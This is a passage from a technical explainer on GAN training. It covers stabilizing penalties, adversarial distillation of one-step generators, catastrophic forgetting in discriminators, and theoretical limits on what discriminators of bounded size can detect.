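For neural networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple versions. $R_1$ penalizes the squared gradient of the score at real examples, and $R_2$ penalizes it at generated ones. They proved that either penalty makes training converge if training starts close enough to a solution, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data. In their image experiments, including all 1,000 ImageNet classes and celebrity faces at 1024×1024 pixels, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with $R_1$ remained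 stable. The penalty in WGAN-GP pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the critic's gradient keeps changing the generator even when the generator already matches the data.

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) limits the steepness of the score by rescaling the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The method divides each layer's matrix by this norm, so no layer's matrix can lengthen a vector. If the activation functions between the layers do not stretch their inputs either, the score can change by no more than the input does. As *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains, this limit applies everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the points where training computes it.

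However, limiting the slope is not enough to stop the circling. If the slope of the Dirac-GAN's critic can take any value between −1 and 1, a small orbit around the equilibrium never reaches the limit and continues as before. Limiting the slope also does not make a frozen judge safe to optimize against. The SN-GANs whose generators deteriorated once their discriminators stopped training were using spectral normalization, which limits the slope.

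*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates, without limiting the discriminator's steepness, so that the discriminator can keep up with a slowly changing generator. The paper proves convergence to a local equilibrium, assuming that the discriminator would converge for any fixed generator. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because its critic has no best slope, and Mescheder and colleagues found that the method did not help there. With learning rates $a$ and $b$, simultaneous steps still multiply the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+ab}$ per step in the long run.

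### When the discriminator separates the data perfectly

A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so the Dirac-GAN's critic always gives the generator some direction. A neural network can instead become flat at exactly the points where the generator needs a slope, which is how the gradient vanished in the DCGAN experiments. Arjovsky and Bottou proved a bound on what is left. Suppose real and generated data lie on surfaces that a perfect discriminator can separate, and the trained discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of that perfect one in both value and slope. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient is then smaller than

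$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its weights. If further training reduces $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001, this ceiling falls from about 1% of $M$ to 0.1%.

The gradient of the non-saturating loss divides the discriminator's slope by its score, and both are close to zero near a perfect discriminator. If the small errors in each were independent random noise, their ratio would follow a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledge that independence is too strong an assumption, but the large, noisy gradients they measured fit the prediction.

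Their remedy was to add random noise to both the real and the generated images before the discriminator receives them. The noise thickens the two surfaces until they overlap, so no discriminator can separate them perfectly. The gradient then pulls generated samples towards nearby real data. They also proved that the Wasserstein distance between the clean distributions is small when the noise is small and the noisy distributions are close. In the Dirac-GAN, such noise makes training with the 2014 loss converge. Gradient penalties that push the discriminator's slope towards zero began as a way to approximate this noise without adding it.

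### R3GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan et al., 2025) combines these penalties with a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample against a real one. An ordinary discriminator can sometimes separate all the real data from all the generated data with a single boundary, and the generator can then succeed by moving its samples just past it, wherever that is. The relativistic loss keeps a boundary near every real example. This removes the poor local solutions in which the generator omits part of the data, but it does not ensure that gradient descent reaches a good solution. In the Dirac-GAN, the real point always scores 0, so subtracting its score changes nothing and the parameters circle as before.

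Huang and colleagues tested the ordinary and relativistic losses on stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 digit combinations. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged under both losses, and under the relativistic loss it did so at every penalty strength they tried. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, the generator produced 693 of the combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. They attribute the divergence to the discriminator's gradient, which exploded at generated images. Early in training those images are far from the real ones, so a penalty at real images has little effect on the gradient there. The convergence proof for $R_1$ does not cover this case because it assumes that training is already near the solution.

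The full model, R3GAN, omits most of the special techniques in StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator. On 256×256 faces, it reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID uses the features of a fixed network to measure the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, and lower is better. Only a little of the improvement came directly from the new loss. In shorter training runs, removing StyleGAN2's techniques raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network architecture lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the change of architecture possible.

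R3GAN's recall is a more recent measurement of variety than the duplicate tests. Recall estimates the share of real images that the generator's range covers. R3GAN scored 0.49 on these faces, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. Across datasets, its recall was similar to or slightly below that of diffusion models. The R3GAN tests did not include high-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image models.

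### Discriminators for one-step image and video generators

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it over tens of steps. Distillation trains a faster network, the student, to do this in one or a few steps. A student trained only to match the slower model's outputs tends to produce blurry images, so many developers train a discriminator alongside it. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes several recent video generators built this way. Discriminators have thus returned to large-scale generation mainly to refine generators that already produce recognizable images.

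Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, trained a generator and a discriminator with 8 billion parameters each, and produced two-second videos at 1280×720 pixels in a single step. Both networks started from the same diffusion model. Adversarial training of the diffusion model itself collapsed, so they first distilled the generator into a blurry one-step version. They also needed a gradient penalty, but the usual software for training such large networks could not compute the exact $R_1$. Their substitute compares the discriminator's output at a real sample $x$ with its output at a slightly noisy copy:

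$$\big\lVert D(x)-D(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is small. Without this term, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced only coloured plates. This is what one would expect from a discriminator that separates the data perfectly.

Even with the penalty, the image model's quality eventually declined, so Lin and colleagues kept the version from after 350 generator updates, before the decline began. They then asked people to compare its images with those of the original diffusion model, which took 25 steps. The scores below are the share of comparisons that favoured the one-step model minus the share that favoured the original.

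| Criterion | One-step images | One-step videos |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity (detail, colour, realism) | +37.2% | +10.4% |
| Structural integrity (correct objects and bodies) | −13.1% | −38.5% |

The students also matched their text prompts less well. So a discriminator that kept training on real data improved texture and colour while the shapes of objects got worse. Lin and colleagues suspect a one-step generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of image. If so, a better discriminator would not fully solve the problem.

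They gave the discriminator clean samples because they found that noise led to artifacts. Many other methods add noise, and Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, measured how much noise helps. Sampling noise levels over the whole range, from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), gave an FID of 2.43. Leaving out the levels below 0.3 worsened it to 9.98, since heavy noise hides most of the differences between real and generated images. Leaving out those above 0.8 improved it slightly to 2.31, but training failed when they left out everything above 0.7. Peng and colleagues explain that with too little noise the discriminator overfits and the generator collapses onto a few outputs, much as one would expect from the geometry of separate surfaces.

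They combine the discriminator with score distillation, a method that estimates the same gradient in another way. Because the ideal discriminator's odds equal $p/q$, the slope of its log-odds is

$$\nabla_x\log p(x)-\nabla_x\log q(x).$$

Score distillation takes an estimate of $\nabla_x\log p$ from the frozen diffusion model and an estimate of $\nabla_x\log q$ from a second diffusion model that keeps training on the generator's outputs. Part of the judge must therefore still be updated as the generator changes. Score distillation works better at high noise and the discriminator at low noise, so Peng and colleagues train each mostly in the range where it works better. The combined method reached an FID of 1.39 in one step on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels.

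*High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) freezes part of the discriminator, which it describes as common practice. It trains only small networks, or heads, that turn features from a frozen copy of the diffusion model into scores. This saves computation, but Lin and colleagues obtained better quality by training every parameter. The small heads can also overfit. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) found that $R_1$ considerably improved such a discriminator, but warns that too strong a penalty can make the computation numerically unstable. The risk of mode collapse also depends on the task. *SeedVR2* (2025), which restores damaged video in one step, reports no mode collapse and attributes this to the low-quality video that the generator receives as input.

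*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a partly frozen discriminator can go wrong over a long run. Its critic passes images through a frozen vision network, mixes the resulting features using random weights, and feeds the mixture to trainable Transformer heads. A standard Transformer head collapsed, but one with spectral normalization and other limits on its slope trained well. However, when the random weights stayed fixed throughout training, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. This decline did not show in the critic's scores, which kept a steady margin of about 5 between real and generated images.

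When Li and colleagues replaced the mixture with a new random one, the margin fell to about 0. This result alone proves little, because heads trained on one mixture would probably fail on another in any case. A second test avoids this problem by training a new linear classifier on each mixture. Real and generated images were harder to tell apart through the mixture used in training than through a new one. The generator appears to have corrected the differences that the critic could detect through its fixed mixture and left others in place.

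Li and colleagues then redrew the mixture every 5,000 steps while keeping the trained heads and the generator. FID kept improving, without the late decline. With this change and a penalty on the slope of each of the critic's many outputs, the one-step version of the text-to-image model SDXL reached an FID of 11.03, better than the multi-step original's. The heads had always trained on the generator's newest outputs, so in this case retraining them was not enough while the features they received stayed fixed.

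## What a discriminator remembers and what it forgets

Over 200,000 training steps with batches of 64, a discriminator scores almost 13 million generated images, from noise in the first steps to nearly realistic images in the last. If it kept everything it learned from them, it would be a general detector of unrealistic images, and people could freeze it and use it to judge images elsewhere. But discriminators keep only part of what they learn, and how much they keep varies with the dataset, the network and the loss.

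### How an old fake becomes acceptable again

Suppose a face generator produces smears early in training and then moves on to sharp faces with misplaced eyes. Once the smears leave the training batches, the loss no longer keeps their score low, as with the grey smear E in the earlier example. Their score is likely to change, because the discriminator scores every image with the same weights, and updates that lower the scores of faces with misplaced eyes shift other scores too. If the score of smears rises far enough, the gradient can lead the generator back to producing them.

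The discriminator's forgetting is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on one task after another loses its ability to do the earlier ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran (*Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, 2018) and Liang and colleagues (*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*) independently described GAN training in these terms. The real data stay the same, but each new version of the generator gives the discriminator a new classification task. Liang and colleagues note that these changes are worse than random drift because the generator trains specifically to make the discriminator fail.

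Forgetting can even lower the loss. In a simple example, the real data is at 0, a current fake is at +1 and an old fake is at −1. The discriminator has two hidden units, each of which can lower the score on one side of 0 by 1 per unit of distance.

| Use of the two units | Score at 0 (real) | Score at +1 (current fake) | Score at −1 (old fake) | Loss on the current fake | Loss on both fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
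| Both on the right | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| One on each side | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The losses are those of the 2014 objective, in which a fake with raw score $r$ adds $\log(1+e^r)$ to the loss. If the batch contains only the current fake, putting both units on the right gives the lower loss, and the old fake then scores as high as the real data. If the old fake is added to the batch, that placement gives the higher loss.

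Thanh-Tung and Tran prove a more general version for the Dirac-GAN, the one-dimensional example in which all the real data are at 0. They give the discriminator a hidden layer with bounded weights and show that its best response to a single current fake slopes in one direction only. When they added one old fake to the training data, the discriminator had a peak at the real point by iteration 10, and the generator settled close to it, with small fluctuations that they attribute to the large learning rate. The original linear discriminator could not have used the old fake this way, because a line has no peak. Replaying old fakes therefore helps only if the discriminator can separate the real data from both old and new fakes at once.

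### Forgetting in training runs

Thanh-Tung and Tran tested whether the discriminator forgets on the ring of eight Gaussians. At iteration 3,000, the generator's samples were all in one small region. By iteration 3,500, the generator had moved, and the discriminator classified the samples from iteration 3,000 as real. Its scores increased with distance from the current fakes, whether or not there was any real data there, and the generator kept rotating around the ring.

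In one experiment on handwritten digits, researchers tracked the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of generated images from iteration 10,000 to iteration 200,000. Under the ordinary loss, each image's score rose and fell with no apparent pattern. With a penalty on the discriminator's slope between real and generated images, the scores stayed consistently below 0.5. They argue that the penalty helps make each real image a local peak of the score. The discriminator then rejects fakes on every side of that peak, so learning about the newest fakes does not overwrite what it learned about older ones. Slope penalties, introduced to stop training from circling, may therefore also reduce forgetting.

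The digit networks were fully connected, and convolutional networks did better. A DCGAN trained on celebrity faces forgot less, and its discriminator's score peaked at many real faces. On CIFAR-10, whose small photographs are more varied, the same design could not distinguish real images from noisy copies. At one point in training, the score rose almost steadily along a line from one noisy copy, through the real image, to a noisy copy on the other side. Later it fell along the same line.

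Liang and colleagues measured forgetting more directly. While a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits, they saved a set of 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals. They then reset the discriminator's weights and trained it to convergence on each set in order, along with real digits but no older fakes. After each stage, they measured the share of held-out fakes from every earlier set that the discriminator still recognised as fake. The share for the preceding set dropped steeply as soon as training moved on to the next one. This shows that a discriminator can forget quickly, but not how much the original one forgot during its own run, because it never trained to convergence on one version of the generator and the generator changed gradually.

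In *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) tested how much a discriminator's internal features reveal about an image's class. Every 100,000 iterations of an ImageNet run, they trained a linear classifier to predict the class from those features. The classifier's accuracy rose for the first 500,000 iterations and then fell, so the discriminator had learned something about what images show, without any labels, and later lost it. This is indirect evidence of forgetting, since a network could lose the difference between a boat and a truck and still reject every old fake. Many of these runs also diverged after about 500,000 iterations, and Chen and colleagues report a correlation between the divergence and the loss of information without establishing which caused the other.

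In *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, Mangalam and Garg trained a GAN on stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 digit combinations, and fitted a small classifier to the discriminator's features at each epoch. The classifier's accuracy dropped significantly before the generator collapsed completely. During the collapse, the features were almost as uninformative as those of a discriminator with random weights. This order is consistent with the idea that forgetting contributes to mode collapse. However, collapse could also cause forgetting, because a discriminator needs very little knowledge to reject a single repeated fake. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that forgetting and collapse make each other worse.

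### Tournaments between saved networks

If forgetting were severe in every run, a late discriminator would accept samples from an early generator. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) tested saved discriminators against generators from other points in the same run. In each match, a discriminator judged one batch of real images and one batch of generated ones, and every misjudged image counted as a win for the generator. They then used the kind of rating system that ranks chess players to turn the results into a score for each network.

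In one experiment, 20 snapshots of a DCGAN's discriminator played against 20 snapshots of its generator, all from training on photographs of house numbers. Averaged over all the discriminators, later generators won more often than earlier ones, and the trend followed an independent measure of quality. Matches between early generators and late discriminators were among the most informative. Without matches between distant snapshots, the average win rate no longer tracked progress, although the chess-style rating still did. These results are what we would expect if late discriminators still rejected crude early samples, so there was probably little forgetting of that kind in this run.

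The result was different on a simpler problem, reproducing a 50-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The generator had mastered this by iteration 8,000, and discriminators saved from then on no longer gave useful judgments, apparently not even of the poor generators from earlier in the run. A perfect generator leaves the discriminator with nothing to tell apart, so the loss no longer rewards retaining what the discriminator learned earlier.

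Olsson and colleagues then trained a Chekhov GAN on the same task. In this method, each network also trains against ten past versions of its opponent, chosen at random from the whole run. Its discriminators could still judge past generators after iteration 8,000, and the resulting ratings matched the generators' true error better. Both kinds of discriminator kept training to the end, so continued training against past generators preserved this ability.

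The tournaments also included generators that the discriminators had never trained against. In a larger tournament on images of house numbers, discriminator snapshots from three GANs scored five GAN generators and an autoregressive model, which produces an image pixel by pixel. The ranking placed the real photographs narrowly first and broadly agreed with the researchers' own visual impressions, which they describe as anecdotal. So what a discriminator learns can carry over to unfamiliar fakes. However, these rankings came from up to 60 discriminators saved at different stages of training, and such a group retains early knowledge even if the later discriminators have lost it.

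The committee had more trouble with distorted photographs. It gave very low ratings to noisy images, perhaps because early generators produce a lot of noise, but blur made little difference. Adding a few small black rectangles lowered the rating more than covering the whole image in black, which lowered it only slightly more than brightening did. Olsson and colleagues point out that training does not require a discriminator to call unfamiliar images fake. It learns which of two sets an image resembles more, so it could classify an image that resembles neither as either real or fake.

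### The BigGAN memorization test

A discriminator can also fail on real images it has not seen. BigGAN's developers suspected that its discriminator was memorizing the training photographs, so they ran discriminators from before training collapsed on ImageNet's training images and on its held-out validation images. According to the results quoted in the forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, the discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of the validation images. Changing the regularization made no difference.

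*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* concludes that BigGAN's discriminator memorizes the training data. The researchers do not consider this a fault, since the discriminator's job is to distil that data into a useful signal for the generator, not to generalize. The generator itself did not seem to copy the training set, because its samples were visibly different from the nearest training images and it could blend smoothly between dissimilar samples.

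The forum post questions the interpretation because a discriminator that accepted only memorized images would reject nearly all the held-out ones, so its accuracy on them should be close to 0%, not 50%. The poster first suggested that discriminators might generalize surprisingly well despite memorizing. Another participant replied that a coin flip would achieve 50%, and that 0% accuracy would be perfect information with the labels reversed. The poster then came to think that the network behaves nonsensically outside the training set and the generator's outputs, which results in chance-level accuracy.

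The coin-flip argument assumes that the discriminator accepts generated images about as often as held-out real ones. The validation set contains only real photographs, so the 50% figure is the share of real photographs that the discriminator accepts and doesn't measure how often it accepts generated images. The BigGAN discriminator's loss was close to zero before collapse, which suggests that it rejected nearly all generated images. If so, it accepted held-out photographs far more often than generated images and had learned something general about real images. It would still be a poor judge at its usual threshold, because it would reject nearly half of all new photographs.

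A commenter on the post raised a different problem for the memorization account. BigGAN also trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, and those runs remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. With batches of 2,048, half a million iterations would cover the dataset only about 3.4 times, which seems too few for memorizing individual pictures. The commenter also asked why random distortions of the training images improve GANs if the discriminator does not learn what makes an image realistic. Distortions may help by making memorization harder, but the post contains no test of this and cites no validation test for the JFT-300M models.

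Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a smaller GAN trained with class labels. A linear classifier on its discriminator's features did far better on training images than on test images. Despite this overfitting, the features were useful for new photographs. The classifier identified the right class among 1,000 for 34% of the test images, compared with 8% using features from a GAN trained without labels.

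### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is replay, which trains the discriminator on stored older fakes as well as current ones. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Shrivastava and colleagues that filled half of each batch with old samples. This requires storage and halves the number of current fakes in each batch. Thanh-Tung and Tran consider replay inefficient for images because the number of samples needed to describe a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. This objection may be too strong, since the discriminator only needs enough examples to keep rejecting the old distribution, not a full description of it, and ten past generators were sufficient on a 50-dimensional Gaussian task. But the clearest results for replay come from that task and the Dirac-GAN, which are both much simpler than generating photographs.

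Liang and colleagues avoided storing samples by penalizing changes to important weights, a technique called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The discriminator's loss gains the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a current weight, $\bar\theta_i$ is an average of its past values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $S_i$ adds up the squared gradients of the loss with respect to that weight at past checkpoints, so weights that strongly affected earlier performance become harder to move. Because early discriminators are poor, the method also has to forget them gradually. In the best setting on the ring of Gaussians, a checkpoint lost 1% of its influence every ten steps and kept 37% of it after 1,000 steps.

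Over ten runs on the ring, EWC raised the average Inception Score from 2.8 to 7.7; real data would score about 7.9. A simpler penalty, which kept all the weights near their recent average regardless of importance, reached 7.3, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which weights mattered. Liang and colleagues note that EWC can also be seen as slowing the discriminator down, so the better samples may not be due to better memory. In a test on image captions, EWC slightly improved the generated sentences but made them slightly less varied.

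Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, gave the discriminator a second task that does not depend on the generator. It had to recognise whether a real photograph was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which requires some knowledge of objects and scenes. They motivated this with a small experiment in which they trained a classifier to separate one CIFAR-10 class from the rest and switched to another class every 1,000 iterations. At each switch, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level of random guessing. When they added the rotation task, accuracy improved steadily and no longer dropped to 50%.

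In the full GAN, the rotation task prevented the late loss of class information. After a million iterations, the linear classifier reached 38% accuracy on ImageNet using features from the best version, compared with 8% using features from the unlabelled GAN. Training on rotation alone gave only 20%, so the discriminator also learned something about real images from training against the generator.

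Mangalam and Garg added new discriminators during training. Their program keeps a few real images as probes and compares the scores the existing discriminators give them. An unusually high score suggests that the generator has stopped producing that kind of image, so the program adds another discriminator. Most generated images go to whichever discriminator scores them lowest, so each one can specialise in certain fakes and retain what it learned about them while the generator is producing other kinds of images.

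The table compares results within each experiment. The rows are not comparable with one another, because the networks and training lengths differ.

| Remedy | Dataset and model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | CIFAR-10, DCGAN | FID (lower is better) | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| EWC | CIFAR-10, DCGAN with spectral normalization | FID | 27.2 | 25.5 |
| EWC | CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP | FID | 30.2 | 29.7 |
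| Rotation task | ImageNet, no labels | FID | 56.7 | 47.6 |
| Rotation task | CelebA-HQ faces | FID | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| Extra discriminators | CIFAR-10, BigGAN | FID | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Extra discriminators | CIFAR-10, SN-GAN | FID | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Extra discriminators | Stacked MNIST, DCGAN | Combinations found, of 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |

EWC helped less where the discriminator already had a limit on its slope, which fits Thanh-Tung and Tran's view that such limits reduce forgetting on their own. The rotation task made results worse on faces. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of the face images and to rotation being less informative for faces.

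Much of the rotation task's benefit may come from better training of the discriminator rather than from protection against forgetting. With certain optimizer settings and one discriminator step per generator step, adding the task lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 87.9 to 19.7. Without the task, a second discriminator step on current samples lowered FID almost as much, to 20.2, and adding the task then lowered it only to 17.9.

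Adding discriminators has a similar complication, because it increases the judge's total size as well as its memory. But size alone does not seem to explain the gain. Mangalam and Garg got their best results with three or fewer discriminators, and settings that produced more than seven worsened BigGAN's FID from its original 8.9 to 14.2.

Thanh-Tung and Tran proposed giving real images ten times as much weight in the discriminator's loss, which adds essentially no computation. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Inception Score over ten runs from 2.1 to 3.4. But Liang and colleagues reported 7.0 for an ordinary DCGAN on the same dataset, and Mangalam and Garg reported 6.0, so the 2.1 baseline had largely failed. Mangalam and Garg also found that the method did worse than a plain DCGAN on simple real-world datasets such as CIFAR-10.

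### Filtering samples with the generator's own discriminator

Forgetting matters much less if the discriminator only has to judge its current generator. Discriminator rejection sampling relies on this. After training, it draws samples from the generator and uses the discriminator's score to decide which ones to keep. The ideal discriminator's odds, $D^*/(1-D^*)$, equal the density ratio $p/q$. If $M$ is the highest value of this ratio, the method keeps each sample with probability

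$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}.$$

In the example, the generator produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratios of real to generated probability are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. The method keeps every A, 40% of the Bs and 16% of the Cs. It discards 60% of all samples, and the remainder has exactly the proportions of the real data, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This requires no update to the generator or the discriminator.

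The same frozen discriminator would distort the output of a second generator that already produces A, B and C in the right proportions. Filtering that generator's samples with the old scores would give 77% A, 18% B and 5% C, a total variation distance of 0.27 from the data. This is almost as bad as the 0.30 of the first generator without any filtering.

Filtering also cannot add a kind of output that the generator never produces, and the exact correction requires an ideal discriminator. Real discriminators can be much less reliable. A commenter on *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* used one to rank images and at first got strange results, partly because of a programming error. The ranking worked much better after other people fixed the error, but the commenter reported that it still did not really match realism.

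## What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

Better training can reduce circling, vanishing gradients and forgetting. But even if it eliminated these problems and the discriminator reached its best possible weights against every generator, the discriminator could still compare real and generated data only by using functions its network can compute. A generator could therefore produce the wrong distribution while even the best discriminator of that size did little better than guess.

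### The distance that a set of discriminators can measure

Let $\mathcal F$ be a set of possible discriminators, each of which gives every output a score between 0 and 1. The distance that this set can measure between the real distribution $p$ and the generated distribution $q$ is the largest gap in average score that any member achieves:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[D(x)]\Big|.$$

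In the A, B and C example, the real proportions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If $\mathcal F$ contains every possible function, the distance is 0.3. Now suppose the discriminator must give A and C the same score. Together, A and C make up 0.7 of both the real and the generated data, so every discriminator of this kind has the same average score on both. The distance is therefore 0, and retraining the discriminator would not change it.

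In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "neural net distance" for the case where $\mathcal F$ contains all networks of a given design with a limited number of parameters. The usual theory of GANs assumes much larger sets of discriminators.

| Set of discriminators | Distance | Does a small value mean similar distributions? | Can a moderate number of samples estimate it in high dimensions? |
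|---|---|---|---|
| All functions, with the 2014 loss | Jensen–Shannon | Yes | No |
| All functions that change no faster than their input | Wasserstein | Yes | No |
| Networks with a limited number of parameters | Neural net distance | Not always | Yes |

The last column matters because training uses only samples. If two separate sets of samples come from the same high-dimensional Gaussian, scaled so that a typical sample has length 1, the true distance between their distributions is zero. But two random samples are almost always about 1.4 apart, so no point in one set has a close neighbour in the other. Arora and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is then at least 1.1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, its maximum, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Adding a limited amount of noise to the samples, Arjovsky and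 Bottou's remedy for vanishing gradients, leaves the divergence close to its maximum.

The neural net distance does not have this problem, and a Wasserstein GAN minimizes it in practice because its critic is also a network. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), the distance is zero only for identical distributions, as a true mathematical distance must be, if weighted sums of the discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. But training at best makes the distance small, and two very different distributions can have a small neural net distance.

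### A generator with a limited number of images

Suppose the discriminators have $k$ parameters, and $L$ limits how strongly a change in those parameters can affect a score. Draw $n$ random images from the real distribution and build a generator that outputs only these images, each equally often. Arora and colleagues prove that for some constant $c$, if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{c\,k\,\log(Lk/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

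then with probability at least $1-e^{-k}$ this generator is within $\varepsilon$ of the real distribution in neural net distance. The real data may contain exponentially many kinds of image, nearly all of which the generator leaves out.

The proof starts with a single discriminator, whose average score on $n$ random real images is probably close to its average on all real images. By a standard bound, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. There are infinitely many discriminators, but two with almost the same weights give almost the same scores, so the proof only needs to check a finite grid of weights. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights $k$, while the chance of error at each point shrinks exponentially with $n$. Once $n$ is somewhat larger than $k/\varepsilon^2$, these chances add up to less than 1, so there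 is some set of $n$ images on which every discriminator's average score is close to its average on all real images.

With a finite number $N$ of discriminators, the same argument needs $n>\ln(2N)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which gives the following numbers.

| Number of discriminators | Images sufficient for a gap of at most 0.1 | Images sufficient for a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 381 | 1,521 |
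| 1 million | 726 | 2,902 |
| 1 trillion | 1,417 | 5,665 |
| All settings of a million 16-bit parameters | 555 million | 2.2 billion |

The last row shows how little the theorem guarantees about networks of practical size. A DCGAN trained on celebrity faces appeared to produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, far below the hundreds of millions this bound would allow. The theorem gives a number of images that is enough to pass every discriminator of limited size, but does not predict how many a trained generator will produce. Arora and Zhang found that the estimated number of faces grew with the discriminator's size, which fits the theorem but does not confirm it.

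Giving the discriminator more real images does not remove the limit, which comes from its number of parameters. Comparing generated images with one another is more effective. A generator that can produce only 1,417 different images could fool a trillion discriminators that each score one image at a time, but a batch of 45 of its samples would contain a duplicate more than half the time.

Arora and colleagues also show that such a generator can be part of an approximate equilibrium, in which neither network can gain much by changing alone. A mixture of roughly $k\log k/\varepsilon^2$ generators is enough, even if each produces a single image, and one network with about $k^2$ parameters can imitate the whole mixture. The discriminator can then do little better than answer ½ every time. This result inspired them to train mixtures of five generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10, which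 reached an Inception Score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single DCGAN and 7.34 for one about five times the size.

### Generators that pass every efficient discriminator

A larger discriminator may not solve the problem, even though the generator is also a network of limited size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, use an idea from cryptography to argue that a somewhat larger discriminator would probably still fail to detect some generators that have learned the wrong distribution.

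A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short string of random bits into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. A test is efficient if its size grows only polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its cube. The test may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than any inverse power of the length. A pseudorandom generator is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

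Goldreich's construction is a leading candidate. For each output bit, it picks a few input positions at random, keeps them fixed, and applies the same small rule to the bits there. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the rule takes five bits. It adds the first three, adds 1 if the last two are both 1, and outputs 1 if the total is odd. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 give a total of 3, so the output bit is 1.

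With 50 input bits and 200 output bits, this procedure can produce at most $2^{50}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. By a counting argument, at least 97% of all 200-bit strings differ from every output in more than 40 positions, so the output distribution is far from uniform in Wasserstein distance. A discriminator could detect this by trying all $2^{50}$ inputs to see whether any produces a given string, but the number of inputs to try doubles with every extra input bit.

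Chen and colleagues turn this procedure into a GAN generator in three steps.

1. **From bits to bits.** Each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, so a neural network of fixed size can compute it. Suppose some polynomial-size discriminator gave the outputs a noticeably different average score from random bits. Comparing its score with a suitable threshold would then give a yes-or-no test, and an ordinary logic circuit of polynomial size could carry out that test. This would contradict the assumption that the bits are pseudorandom.
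2. **From bits to realistic outputs.** The generator groups its output bits into blocks and reads each block as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It then feeds these numbers into a network that would produce the target distribution exactly if the numbers were truly random. A discriminator that could detect the difference here could be attached to that network to detect it in the original bits.
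3. **From Gaussian inputs to bits.** GAN generators usually start from Gaussian numbers, so a first layer turns negative inputs into −1 and positive ones into +1. Inputs very close to zero come out somewhere in between, but the layer can be steep enough to make them rare.

The resulting generator has a fixed number of layers if the target network does. No discriminator whose size, depth and steepness grow polynomially can tell the generator's outputs from the target, even though the Wasserstein distance between the two stays above a positive constant. The theorem covers any target that such a network can produce, as long as no list of $2^m$ outputs comes close to it, where $m$ is the number of generator inputs.

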